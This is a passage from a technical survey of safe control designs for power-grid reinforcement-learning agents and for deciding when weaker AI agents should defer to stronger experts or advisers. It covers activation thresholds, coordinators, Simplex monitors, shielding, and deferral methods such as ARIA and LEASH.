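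In their 2025 survey, van der Sar and colleagues measured how much the outer rules matter by changing one at a time on the 14-substation grid. Their agent was a PPO network whose actions took effect without a simulator check, and each episode lasted four weeks. They trained every version five times and averaged the results on episodes kept back for validation. Without an opponent, the agents completed the following shares of episodes:

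| Threshold in training | Run at 0.80 | Run at 0.90 | Run at 0.95 | Run at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13.0% | 56.8% | 64.6% | 60.6% |
| 0.90 | 10.8% | 46.6% | 74.6% | 75.6% |
| 0.95 | 1.8% | 42.4% | 78.6% | 91.6% |
| 0.99 | 2.4% | 32.0% | 73.8% | 92.6% |

Each row describes the same trained networks. Changing only the run-time threshold took the networks trained at 0.95 from completing almost no episodes to completing more than nine in ten. Part of the reason may be that these networks have no experience of acting at 0.80, but that can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained at 0.80 also did badly at that threshold. A low threshold also gives an imperfect agent more chances to make a harmful change when doing nothing would have been fine.

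The opponent made the task far harder, and no agent completed an episode against it. Agents trained against the opponent still survived longest with the highest threshold, lasting 7.0% of the episode at 0.99 compared with 1.7% at 0.80. These figures are low partly because losing certain lines leaves this grid almost impossible to operate, according to de Jong and colleagues, whom Van der Sar and colleagues cite.

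The results don't show that late action is always best. The experiments tested no threshold above 0.99, and Grid2Op tolerates short overloads. An agent that simulates its choices would also do less damage at a low threshold. HUGO, for instance, gained from acting at 0.85, but only when it had target topologies.

Van der Sar and colleagues used the same method to test the rules for reconnecting lines and for returning to the original topology. The table compares agents that never had a rule with agents that gained it, lost it or kept it after training.

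| Rule and measure | Never had it | Gained it after training | Lost it after training | Had it throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnection: share of episode survived, with opponent | 3.75% | 5.48% | 2.54% | 5.74% |
| Reversion below 0.9: episodes completed, no opponent | 78.6% | 78.4% | 34.0% | 87.8% |

Reconnection helped whether or not the network had trained with it. Reversion helped only networks that had trained with it, although it typically acted just three or four times in an episode. In both cases, an agent trained with the rule and then run without it did worse than one that had never had it. The network had come to depend on the rule, much as a junior can depend on rescue, so a designer who later removes a rule may need to retrain the agent.

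Without an opponent, the reconnection rule made little difference because lines rarely disconnected. Another rule that disconnected overloaded lines early had no clear effect in either setting.

The gains from separate rules don't simply add up when the rules are combined. Van der Sar and colleagues combined their best settings in the "Rainbow" agent, which completed 94.0% of episodes without an opponent. When they lowered its threshold from 0.99 back to 0.95, it completed 96.3%, even though the same change had reduced the plain agent's completion rate by 14 points. Greedy search over 133 actions completed every episode but took about 370 milliseconds per decision, while the networks took two or three.

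### Splitting the decision between levels

A single network has to choose among all the actions on its list, whereas a hierarchy can split that choice into two smaller decisions about which substation to change and how to rearrange it.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2023) describes a three-level hierarchy that Manczak and colleagues built in 2023. At the top, a fixed rule determines whether to act. In the middle, a trained agent picks a substation. At the bottom, either an exhaustive search or a second trained agent chooses that substation's arrangement.

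Their own design keeps the rule at the top and replaces the trained agent in the middle with another rule, which ranks substations by how heavily their lines are loaded. Each substation has its own learning agent, and the system consults these agents in that order, skipping any that proposes no change.

Several agents that learn at once make each other's task harder. When one agent changes its policy, the results of another agent's actions change too, even if the second agent behaves as before. In the "independent" version, each agent ignores this and values the next situation by its own estimate. In the "dependent" version, agent i instead uses

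value of next situation = pᵢ₁V₁ + pᵢ₂V₂ + … + pᵢₙVₙ

where pᵢⱼ is the estimated probability that agent j acts after agent i, and Vⱼ is agent j's estimate of the future reward. Suppose three agents follow with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their estimates are 10, 6 and 2. The value is then 5 + 1.8 + 0.4 = 7.2. An agent can therefore get credit for leaving the grid in a state that another agent handles well.

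The test grid had only five substations, three of them large enough to need an agent, so there was little reason to divide the work. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that both multi-agent versions reached the best possible score when they learned by PPO, but that a single PPO agent learned faster. Van der Sar and colleagues had tuned the training settings for the multi-agent versions and used published defaults for the single agent, so tuning does not explain the single agent's faster learning.

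### A coordinator that sees the proposals first

In both of these hierarchies, the middle level picks a substation before it knows what that substation's agent will do. De Mol and colleagues argue that a learning agent in this position must predict the proposal, so it ends up solving both halves of the problem. They reversed the order:

1. If every line is below a loading of 0.95, the system does nothing.
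2. Otherwise, each regional agent, typically responsible for one substation, proposes a rearrangement or no change.
3. The coordinator receives all the proposals and selects one.
4. The simulator carries it out, and the reward accumulates until a line passes the threshold again.

Every agent observes the switch positions, line loadings, power flows, production and consumption across the whole grid, and how long each overload has lasted. The reward is higher when lines have more spare capacity. Among the regional agents, only the one the coordinator selected last receives the reward, so an agent that is never selected learns nothing. The coordinator also receives the reward if it is a learner.

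This system also uses fixed rules. It reconnects lines automatically, and between 3 and 6 a.m. it returns the grid to its original topology if a simulation predicts that every line will stay below 90% of its limit.

The training order depends on the regional agents. If they are greedy searches, they need no training, and the coordinator learns by PPO as though it were the only agent. If they are also networks, both levels learn together. A regional agent may then get no reward for a good proposal because the coordinator doesn't choose it, and a good coordinator may have only poor proposals to choose from. To keep the levels synchronized, de Mol and colleagues delayed each update until every agent had collected a minimum amount of experience or one had collected twice that amount.

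### One overload, three substations

Suppose a line has reached 1.04 and three substations could respond. Substation A has two useful arrangements, B has one, and C has none.

| Option (invented figures) | Highest ρ near the substation, next step | Highest ρ on the whole grid, next step | Highest ρ on the whole grid, an hour later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first arrangement | 0.82 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| A, second arrangement | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
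| B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| C, no change | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

The greedy agents in de Mol and colleagues' system minimise the highest loading on the whole grid at the next step. A's agent therefore proposes its second arrangement, B's agent proposes its only one, and C's agent proposes no change. A greedy coordinator would accept A's proposal because its highest loading is 0.92, compared with 0.95 for B's. A trained coordinator may choose B's proposal if it has learned that changes like A's lead to another overload within the hour.

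If each agent considers only the lines near its own substation, A's agent instead proposes its first arrangement, which is best for its region (0.82) but overloads a line elsewhere (1.12). The coordinator can reject it in favour of B's proposal. But if B's agent had nothing useful to offer, the coordinator could only accept the harmful proposal or make no change, because A's agent did not propose its second arrangement.

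De Mol and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting each regional agent observe only its neighbourhood. At present, every agent must learn about the whole grid, so the training data it needs grows rapidly with the number of regions. A limited view would reduce the data needed, but van der Sar and colleagues warn in their survey that a local change can affect lines far away. Only the coordinator could then notice the damage. It would have to learn to recognise such damage, because it receives the agents' proposals but not a simulation of their results.

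### What the coordinator adds

De Mol and colleagues tested several combinations on the 14-substation grid, with and without an opponent that disconnects one of four lines for four hours at a time. The table gives the average number of steps survived out of 8,064. An agent that did nothing survived 1,528 steps without the opponent and 350 with it.

| Regional agents | Coordinator | No opponent | Opponent |
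|---|---|---|---|
| None; one PPO agent | None | 6,744 | 517 |
| None; one greedy search | None | 7,717 | 622 |
| Greedy | Rule based on loading | 6,842 | 594 |
| Greedy | PPO | 7,854 | 924 |
| PPO | Rule based on loading | 1,534 | Not tested |
| PPO | Highest value estimate | 2,316 | Not tested |
| PPO | PPO | 7,511 | 1,122 |
| PPO | PPO, with value estimates | 7,410 | 836 |

Replacing the rule with a trained coordinator, while keeping the same greedy regional agents, raised survival from 6,842 to 7,854 steps, and from 594 to 924 steps against the opponent. The greedy agents still looked only one step ahead, so de Mol and colleagues credit the gain to the coordinator looking further ahead. On a grid with five substations, the rule had worked as well as the trained coordinator.

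With trained regional agents, the choice of coordinator mattered even more. Under the loading rule, they did no better than an agent that never acts. Choosing the proposal with the highest value estimate also worked poorly, perhaps because each regional agent produces its own estimates, which may not be comparable.

De Mol and colleagues consider greedy regional agents with a trained coordinator the strongest design, and it learned fastest. Its lead against the opponent is less certain. Training finished for only two of the ten seeds, and their main training curve for this setting averages only the seeds that did well. In the table, which reports only the best seed of each design, the fully trained system survived longer. The differences between these two designs are also small compared with the variation between scenarios, which has standard deviations of about 900 and 1,000 steps. Even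 the best result against the opponent was less than four days of a four-week episode.

### Search above the network

A coordinator can learn from experience that a change will cause trouble later, but it doesn't work through the consequences of each decision. AlphaZero-style agents do, including the tree-search agent that Zetto and colleagues tested. Such agents came third in the 2021 grid competition and first in 2022.

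From each situation in its search tree, the agent explores the action with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Q is the average reward after that action, and P is the probability that the network gives it. N is the number of visits to the situation, n is the number of those visits in which the agent tried this action, and c sets how much the agent explores. Suppose c is 1 and N is 16. An action with a Q of 0.6, a P of 0.5 and nine visits scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 4 ÷ 10 = 0.8. Another, with a Q of 0.5, a P of 0.3 and two visits, scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 0.9. The agent explores the second action because it has been tried less.

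In the standard configuration, the search stops after 250 simulations or once it has found enough actions that keep the grid calm for a long period. The network then learns to imitate the action the search chose. The search therefore both teaches the network and makes the final decision.

The reward also affected how well the search worked. The agent reached 98.4% survival with a reward of 1 for each step survived and 0 for a blackout or an illegal action. It reached 92.8% with the original reward, which penalises high loading and disconnected lines, and about 56% with a reward that mixed four goals. Zetto and colleagues suggest that penalties for minor overloads discourage the search from exploring sequences that look bad at first but save the grid.

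These agents still relied on hand-written rules. They acted only above a loading of 0.98, reconnected lines automatically, and returned to the original topology when the loading fell below 0.75. Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough, but their experiments give only limited support for this because they report no run without the rules. They varied the threshold for returning to the original topology and found training steadiest at 0.85. The PPO experiments in the 2025 survey are more direct evidence that a learned agent can need such rules, but they don't show whether a long search could replace the rules.

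### A simple controller above a complex one

None of these arrangements guarantees safety. The simulator check doesn't predict far enough ahead, and the trained coordinator may be wrong in situations it has rarely encountered. Where failure is unacceptable, engineers sometimes give final authority to the less capable controller because it is simple enough to verify.

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally runs the system while a monitor watches it. The monitor hands control to a simple, verified controller before the complex one can do irreversible damage.

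The switching condition depends on the set of recoverable situations, R. These are the situations from which the simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Let x be the present situation, u the complex controller's proposed action, and w any disturbance that the designer allows for. If f gives the next situation, the monitor accepts u only if

f(x, u, w) is in R for every possible w

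The monitor accepts an action from the complex controller only if it leads to a situation in R, a set of safe situations that the simple controller can keep the system within. Otherwise, the simple controller acts. A system that starts in R therefore never leaves it, whatever the complex controller proposes. This guarantee doesn't depend on any assumption about the learned policy, but it does depend on an accurate model, a correct limit on disturbances, and a monitor that works.

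The monitor has to intervene before a situation becomes unsafe. Suppose a car is approaching a wall at 20 metres per second, and the simple controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The monitor checks every half-second, and the complex controller proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared.

Over the next half-second, the car would travel 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second. It would then need another 44.1 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore reject the proposal unless the wall is at least 54.35 metres away. At 50 metres, the car can still stop, but only if it doesn't accelerate first. At 30 metres, it is already too late to prevent a collision by switching to the simple controller.

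Overloaded lines create the same problem on the grid. A repair that needs four substation changes takes longer than the simulator allows an overload to last, so it must begin before the line overloads.

An activation threshold resembles a Simplex monitor, but it gives the learned agent control when the grid is under stress, whereas Simplex takes control away from the complex controller as danger approaches. The threshold also comes with no proof that the agent can still recover. The value gate used for intervention during learning differs from Simplex too, because it compares expected rewards rather than checking whether the simple controller can still prevent a failure.

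A Simplex design for the grid would need a verified fallback, and neither inaction nor greedy search qualifies. In the survey, greedy search survived only 9% of the episode against the opponent. Cutting off customers, the operator's last resort, might be a stronger candidate, but engineers would have to show that it works fast enough in every case the design covers.

### Shielding

Shielding applies a similar test to individual actions. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced it for learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Before the agent runs, a program uses a simplified model of the environment to work out which actions are safe:

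1. It starts with every situation that doesn't already break the safety rule.
2. It removes any situation in which every action might lead outside the remaining set.
3. It repeats step 2 until nothing more drops out.

The program removes any situation in which every action might cause a blackout. It has to repeat this step because every action in an earlier situation may then lead, or might lead, to one it has removed. At run time, the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system within the final set of situations. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the agent choose first and replace an unsafe choice.

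The calculation becomes impractical when there are too many situations. De Mol and colleagues count about 390 billion possible topologies for the 14-substation grid, before considering different levels of production and consumption.

They use a much simpler filter that protects against one kind of failure. Every busbar in use must connect to at least two lines, so losing one line alone can't cut off a generator or consumer there. This reduces the list from 178 actions to 73, but it doesn't prevent overloads. In the survey, shortening PPO's list from 133 actions to 73 by the N-1 rule cut completed episodes from 78.6% to 53.6% without an opponent. Agents trained to face the opponent survived slightly longer against it with the shorter list, lasting 6.7% of the episode compared with 5.7%. Other training settings gave better results for the shorter list, so part of the drop may come from tuning.

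### Choosing an arrangement

When there are a few hundred actions and several minutes to decide, exhaustive search triggered by a fixed threshold is a sensible starting point. It needs no training, and on the 14-substation grid without an opponent it beat every learned agent in the survey. If early choices limit later ones, as they do under repeated line failures, a trained coordinator or a deeper search is worth the extra work.

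Longer lists make exhaustive search too slow. The survey's greedy agent took about 2.8 milliseconds per action. Even if each simulation took no longer on the larger, 36-substation grid, testing its 66,918 topology actions would take about three minutes. Repeating the test for ten possible line failures would take half an hour, but the agent must act within five minutes. A network that ranks a shortened list can reduce the simulations to a few.

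Dividing the work among regional agents helps only if the actions are spread across regions. On the 36-substation grid, the agent for substation 16 would still have nearly all the actions to choose from, so the designer would have to shorten its list as well. Greedy regional agents also save no computing time, because together they still simulate every action. De Mol and colleagues suggest training networks to imitate the greedy agents, but they have not yet tested their coordinator on a grid with more than 14 substations.

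The need for a guarantee can override these considerations. If engineers can verify a fallback controller and calculate when it can still recover, a Simplex monitor or a shield can sit above any of the other designs. Otherwise, the designer has to limit what the system may do without a person's approval, because adding more learned agents, even an adviser model for the junior to consult, won't provide the guarantee.

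## Deciding when the junior should ask for help

In deferral, the junior decides when to hand over, so it must judge whether the senior policy would improve the outcome enough to justify the interruption.

### The deferral rule

Suppose the junior would fail at a decision with probability p and the senior policy with probability q. A failure costs L. A request costs c, which covers the senior policy's time, any computing and the delay. The expected costs are:

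acting alone: p × L

asking: c + q × L

Asking is cheaper when p × L is greater than c + q × L, which rearranges to

(p − q) × L > c

If L is 100, q is 0.02 and c is 5, the expected loss from asking is 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 7, so the junior should ask when p is above 0.07.

The junior has to rely on its own estimate of p. If it estimates p at 0.04 when the true value is 0.12, it expects to lose 4 by acting alone and does not ask for help. Its true expected loss is 12, which is 5 more than if it had asked.

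The opposite mistake leads to a smaller loss in this example. A junior that believes p is 0.12 when it is really 0.04 loses 7 by asking, instead of an expected 4 by acting alone. Asking unnecessarily adds at most 7 to the expected loss, while not asking can add up to 93. When failures are this much worse than requests, a junior that is unsure of its own ability should lean towards asking.

A high risk of failure alone does not justify a request. If p is 0.60 and q is 0.58, the senior policy would reduce the expected loss by only 2, while the request would add 5. The junior needs to estimate the difference in failure risk between the two policies, and it may have even less information about the senior policy than about its own.

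The rule also treats each decision separately, but in a running system one early request can prevent several later failures, and a late one may come when the senior policy can no longer help. On the grid, q rises towards 1 as an overloaded line approaches automatic disconnection, so the junior may need to ask well before its own risk of failure is highest.

### Juniors that have never met the expert

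A junior that trains alongside the senior policy can learn from experience when asking for help is worthwhile. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, studied juniors without that experience. In their benchmark, YRC-Bench, the junior masters a set of training tasks alone and then faces changed ones, such as larger mazes, harder video-game levels or blocks of new colours. An expert is now available, but the junior can't see how the expert makes decisions. At every step, a separate rule determines which of them acts, so control can return to the junior after passing to the expert.

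Each step under expert control reduces the net reward by α times the expert's average reward per step. When α is 1, handing over the whole task leaves a net reward of about zero. Danesh and colleagues scored each rule over a range of α values because users will differ in how much they mind being asked.

One study compared 23 methods for deciding when the junior should ask for help, training and testing more than 2,600 policies in 19 environments. Some methods have the junior ask when its action probabilities show low confidence. Others have it ask when the situation looks unlike the training data, and one has it ask at random with a fixed probability.

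No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random did surprisingly well and beat more elaborate methods in several environments. Confidence measures did clearly better than novelty detection in 10 environments, which suggests that the junior can often handle situations that look unfamiliar.

Most of these methods need a threshold, which is hard to set before the expert arrives. Danesh and colleagues simulated the expert's arrival on the training tasks, using the trained junior as the expert and a deliberately undertrained copy as the junior, and kept whichever threshold worked best. In most environments, this worked almost as well as setting the threshold on the real test. But they had excluded environments where they couldn't build a suitably weak copy, and the method had worked poorly in many of those.

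The methods still fell well short of an oracle, a rule trained with PPO on the test tasks with the expert present. Generating rules the way the oracle did brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple to express a good rule for asking. This is plausible, but the oracle also had experience the other methods lacked, so a more flexible rule without that experience might not close the gap.

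Among the oracles, rules based on the raw situation did better in 15 of the 19 environments than rules based only on the junior's internal features or action probabilities. A junior trained only to act alone does not seem to develop an easily readable signal of when it needs help.

All the experts were programs, and every request in a test carried the same penalty. A person's time may be worth more at some moments than at others, and people also make mistakes that these experts don't.

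### Guarantees from asking a mentor

No method for deciding when to ask for help works everywhere, so it matters whether any method can come with a guarantee. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) addresses this question for mistakes that are irreversible. Most learning theory assumes that the learner can recover from its mistakes and can therefore try everything at least once.

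In this model, each action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. Small risks compound, so a learner with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds. The learner can ask a mentor what to do, but only a limited number of times.

Their first result is negative. In general, a learner must either keep asking in a fixed share of all rounds or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. The positive result needs further assumptions:

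- What the learner finds out in one situation carries over to similar situations.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a class of policies that a learner could learn by ordinary means if mistakes were recoverable.

Under these assumptions, they give an algorithm for which both the share of rounds with a request for help and the shortfall from the mentor's performance approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The algorithm asks when the present situation is too far from any in which the mentor has endorsed the action the algorithm is about to take. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), which Plaut also co-wrote, extends the approach to environments where each action affects later situations.

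The guarantee compares the learner with the mentor, so it gives little protection if the mentor is careless. It also applies to the long run, and the learner may need to ask for help many times at the start. The assumption about similarity would be hard to defend on a power grid, where one open switch can turn a good action into a harmful one. A designer would need a measure of distance that treats two grid states as far apart even when they differ only by such a switch.

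### Handing over early or late

The timing of a request for help affects what the junior can learn from it. In an extension of DAgger for robots, an automatic check on the junior's internal signals triggers the alarm that calls the expert, so the junior does not have to recognise the problem itself. The expert completes the task from that point, and the junior later trains on the expert's actions.

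Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *TimelyDAgger* that an expert who takes over too early or too late wastes effort. After an early takeover, much of the recording shows things the robot could already do. When the expert waits too long, the recording starts with the repair of a mistake and may miss the part of the task that the robot needed to learn.

One experiment used a simulated robot that had to open a drawer and grasp an object lying at an unfamiliar angle. The expert took over at one of six fixed steps, and every version trained on the same number of expert actions. After training, the robot succeeded 42% of the time if the expert had taken over immediately and 78% of the time if the expert had taken over at step 80.

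Their own method measures how far the robot's internal features depart from the patterns in successful demonstrations. The robot asks for help when this distance exceeds a threshold γ. After each takeover, the method adjusts the threshold:

new γ = old γ × exp(−β × y)

Here β sets the size of the adjustment, and y depends on the expert's first few actions:

| What happens after the takeover | y | Effect on later requests |
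|---|---|---|
| The expert reverses the robot's last movement | +1 | Earlier |
| The robot would have acted almost as the expert did | −1 | Later |
| Neither | 0 | No change |

With a β of 0.1, a threshold of 10 falls to about 9.05 after a reversal and rises to about 11.05 after an agreement. If both appear, the reversal takes priority.

The method gave the highest success after training in 13 of 15 combinations of task and robot model. However, a program that could finish the task from any takeover point replaced the human expert, and a rule that waited for a failure replaced the human supervisor. The results therefore provide little evidence about supervisors who anticipate trouble.

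The best time to collect training data may also differ from the safest time to hand over control. A late takeover in a simulator only produces a poor recording, but on real equipment it can cause damage, so a designer may have to accept some redundant recordings to get help earlier.

### Alarms, people and GPT-6 Astra

*EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic requests for help with human-initiated takeovers on real robots. Its policy starts from a random action and refines it step by step, guided by a learned quantity called energy. In demonstrations, the energy changes predictably over these steps. If the robot's own refinement departs from that pattern several times in a row, an alarm calls the expert.

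One study compared three ways of triggering a takeover on two tasks, using the same amount of data and training for each. The robot initially succeeded in 0% of block-stacking trials and 30% of garment-folding trials.

| Trigger | Block stacking after training | Garment folding after training |
|---|---|---|
| Energy alarm | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Diff-DAgger, an earlier alarm on a different robot policy | 80.0% | 81.7% |
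| Skilled human operator | 58.3% | 55.0% |

The comparison with the human operator is cleaner because both versions started from the same policy and differed only in the trigger. People may wait until they can see an error, which would explain the late recordings that Zhao and colleagues describe. However, a different operator might do better, and the results cover only two tasks.

In another experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra replaced the human recovery expert. Astra studied the 18 original garment-folding demonstrations, wrote a control script and refined it through practice on the physical robot. It then practised taking over from half-folded garments. After that, it finished the task whenever the alarm sounded.

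Adding six of these recoveries to the original demonstrations raised the robot's unassisted success rate from 30% to 100% in 20 trials. Twenty successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 83%. The experiment also had no matched control with six human recoveries, so it doesn't show that Astra was a better teacher than a person. Zhang, Lei and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Preparing the expert may well have taken more work than the six recoveries, but it could then keep answering alarms without a person present.

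### Asking only during training

A junior can also learn from asking and then work without a senior policy. In *EAPO*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems. During training, it could send questions to up to three copies of a 32-billion-parameter model. Asking was one of the junior's actions, and reinforcement learning shaped when the junior asked.

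The training gradually withdrew this help. At training step s, each expert reply reached the junior with probability

1 ÷ s

The junior received every reply at the first step, 10% of them at the tenth and 1% at the hundredth. In the test, it had no access to an expert.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIMO 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 51.73 | 37.19 | 38.68 | 42.53 |
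| Reinforcement learning alone | 67.16 | 55.09 | 55.22 | 59.16 |
| Reinforcement learning with withdrawn expert access | 70.03 | 58.01 | 64.17 | 64.07 |

The scores are averages over 32 attempts at each problem in three sets of competition mathematics. Expert access added about 5 points on average, with a gain of about 9 on AIMO and 3 on each of the other two sets. The reply rate fell so quickly that the junior had almost no expert help for most of the training. Early help may have been enough to lead it to better strategies. A comparison with slower schedules would test this.

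Song and colleagues report that the junior learned to ask mainly about difficult problems. The finished model can't use that skill because it always works alone. The method therefore suits tasks that a junior can eventually master, but a junior that will always meet problems beyond its ability needs a way to ask for help at run time.

### A cheaper model with an adviser

Language-model agents are a common case of this second kind, because the stronger model is usually available but expensive. The AI company Anthropic offers a tool that lets a cheaper model, the executor, call a stronger model, the adviser, while it works. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation, the adviser receives the full record of the task and returns a plan or correction, typically of 400 to 700 tokens. The adviser can't use tools, and the executor stays in control.

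Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a setup in which a smaller model, the executor, decides when to call a larger model for advice. In the company's own tests, the mid-sized model Sonnet scored 2.7 percentage points higher on a set of programming problems in nine languages with the larger Opus as its adviser, and each task cost 11.9% less. Haiku, a smaller model, scored 41.2% on a web-research test with the adviser and 19.7% without it.

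In the programming comparison, Sonnet alone used a mode in which it reasons at length before answering, while Sonnet with the adviser had that mode switched off. Some of the saving may therefore come from the change of mode rather than from the adviser. Independent tests with matched settings would be better evidence.

The documentation also reports that executors often ask for help too rarely on programming tasks. In Anthropic's tests, a reminder after the first turn raised Haiku's pass rate by about 7 points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet's, and slightly lowered Opus's. On tasks where the executor would normally first ask at the seventh turn or later, a reminder before the second turn coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points. The executor then asked before it had gathered enough information to get useful advice.

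A stricter instruction made Opus consult the adviser before its first change to any file. This raised pass rates by about 7 to 10 points on tasks where Opus had asked too rarely, but caused needless calls on simple tasks. The effect on a mix of tasks was close to zero.

### Learning when advice pays

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARIA, a small controller that decides, in place of the executor, whether to consult an advisor. It decides at fixed points: before each new instruction, when progress stalls and just before the final answer. Its only inputs are the stage of the task, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether the executor has already received advice, which together give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible states.

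The controller learns from complete tasks. Each task earns

return = success − κ × number of consultations

where success is 1 or 0 and κ is the price of one consultation. For each state, the controller averages the returns that followed silence and those that followed consultation, counting only consultations from that point on. It then picks the better option.

Suppose that in one state tasks succeed 50% of the time if the junior consults the senior and 38% of the time if it doesn't, with no further consultations in either case. If κ is 0.03, consulting is worthwhile because the gain of 0.12 exceeds κ. This is the deferral rule with L set to 1. The controller never estimates p or q separately, because the outcomes already reflect the difference between them.

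Sowietzki and colleagues tested ARIA with a cheaper Gemini model as the executor and a stronger one as the adviser, allowing up to four consultations per task. The tasks were fixing software (SWE-bench Verified), working at a command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and serving customers (τ²-bench). The table gives the share of tasks solved and the total cost of the test.

| Who decides when to ask | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ²-bench |
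|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; executor alone | 18.0%, $11.48 | 21.3%, $9.76 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
| The language model directing the work | 29.3%, $15.77 | 30.0%, $18.47 | 87.5%, $6.16 |
| Chance | 28.0%, $17.33 | 30.7%, $22.25 | 85.8%, $8.24 |
| A rule to ask at every opportunity | 34.0%, $21.39 | 35.3%, $27.94 | 87.5%, $9.01 |
| A fixed rule based on Anthropic's advice | 41.3%, $21.50 | 34.7%, $27.47 | 83.3%, $7.13 |
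| ARIA | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |
| Nobody; stronger model does all the work | 62.0%, $45.90 | 51.3%, $60.99 | 98.3%, $22.50 |

ARIA recovered 44% to 81% of the gap in success rate between the weaker and stronger models, at less than half the cost of using the stronger model throughout. The timing of advice mattered for the software tasks. When the weaker model consulted the stronger one at random, it did so almost as often as under ARIA (2.53 times per task against 2.78), but its success rate was 20 percentage points lower.

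The trained controller's advantage over the fixed rule is less certain. On SWE-bench, the 6.7-point difference is about three of the 50 test tasks, and on Terminal-Bench the two scored the same. A designer without enough past tasks to train a controller could reasonably start with a fixed rule.

The four-call limit also affects the result for the rule of asking at every opportunity, which can use up its calls early in a long task. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit to ten, the rule's success rate on SWE-bench rose by 20.7 points, to 54.7%. This was higher than ARIA's result but took nearly twice as many consultations. On τ²-bench, the higher limit reduced success.

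Better timing exposed another problem. In 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on SWE-bench, the main fault was that the executor ignored the advice it received. If the executor acts on only a fraction f of the advice, and ignored advice changes nothing, the deferral rule becomes

f × (p − q) × L > c

With the earlier figures and an f of 0.5, the junior should ask only when p is above 0.12 instead of 0.07. Getting the executor to use good advice may therefore help more than further improving the timing. But an executor that follows all advice would also follow wrong advice.

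### Handing over on statistical signals

LEASH moves control to the stronger model permanently instead of asking for advice. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, designed it for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They first ran the weaker model on about a hundred practice tasks and stored its hidden states, the lists of numbers inside the network as it worked. At run time, each new hidden state gets the score

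u = (distance to past successes)² − (distance to past failures)²

A high score means the current state looks more like the failures. LEASH checks the score before the task starts and after each action, and hands over as soon as the score passes a threshold.

The designer sets the thresholds to hand over a chosen share of tasks. If that share is half and the initial check hands over 20% of all tasks, the later checks must hand over (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 37.5% of the rest.

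With a small open model called Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the junior and Claude Opus 5 as the senior policy, the results were:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Junior alone | 37.40% | Not given |
| Random handover at about the same rate | 61.72% | $0.3768 |
| LEASH without checks after the handover | 67.94% | $0.4050 |
| Full LEASH | 73.66% | $0.4117 |
| Opus 5 throughout | 72.90% | $0.5094 |

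Full LEASH cost 19.2% less than Opus 5 and scored less than one point higher, which is too small a lead to count as an improvement. It handed over 64.1% of the tasks, so the junior handled just over a third of them alone.

The full version of LEASH keeps the junior running as an observer after the handover. Every third step, the junior processes the new situation, and a high score makes Opus reconsider its next action with more effort. These checks added 5.72 points. The random arrangement appears to have had no such checks, so better timing of the handover may account for only about half of LEASH's 12-point lead over it.

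Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of handover timing on the tasks that LEASH handed over most often. LEASH's own timing gave 64.6% success at $0.67 per task, compared with 60.4% at $0.79 when they shuffled the handover times. The signal behind this timing was useful but weak. A step that led to failure scored higher than one that led to success about 58% of the time for one of the two models they examined and 61% for the other, where guessing would give 50%.

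The score estimates p, the junior's risk of failure, but does not account for q. Wang and colleagues prove that their initial check makes the best use of a fixed budget if the benefit of handing over never falls as the score rises. They note that this condition can fail when both models perform poorly on the same task. LEASH would then use part of its budget on a handover that achieves little, as in the earlier example with p at 0.60 and q at 0.58.

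### Self-judged requests and external triggers

The evidence so far favours external triggers over a junior's own judgement, although most of it comes from a few tasks and pairs of models.

| Trigger | What it uses | What it needs beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The junior's own request, as in the advisor tool | The junior's full record of the task | Instructions on when to ask | The junior may not notice its mistakes |
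| A controller trained on outcomes, as in ARIA | A few visible facts about progress | Practice tasks with known outcomes | It may need retraining for different work |
| A statistical alarm, as in LEASH and the robot studies | The junior's internal signals | Access to those signals and records of earlier runs | It measures risk or unfamiliarity, not the benefit of asking |

In the ARIA experiments, the language model directing the work asked for help only 0.41 times per SWE-bench task, and 77% of its requests came in the final third of the task, compared with 47% of ARIA's. The experiments tested one Gemini model without special training in asking for help, so Anthropic's models may behave differently. Anthropic's own tests suggest that instructions can correct some failures to ask, but also cause needless requests elsewhere.

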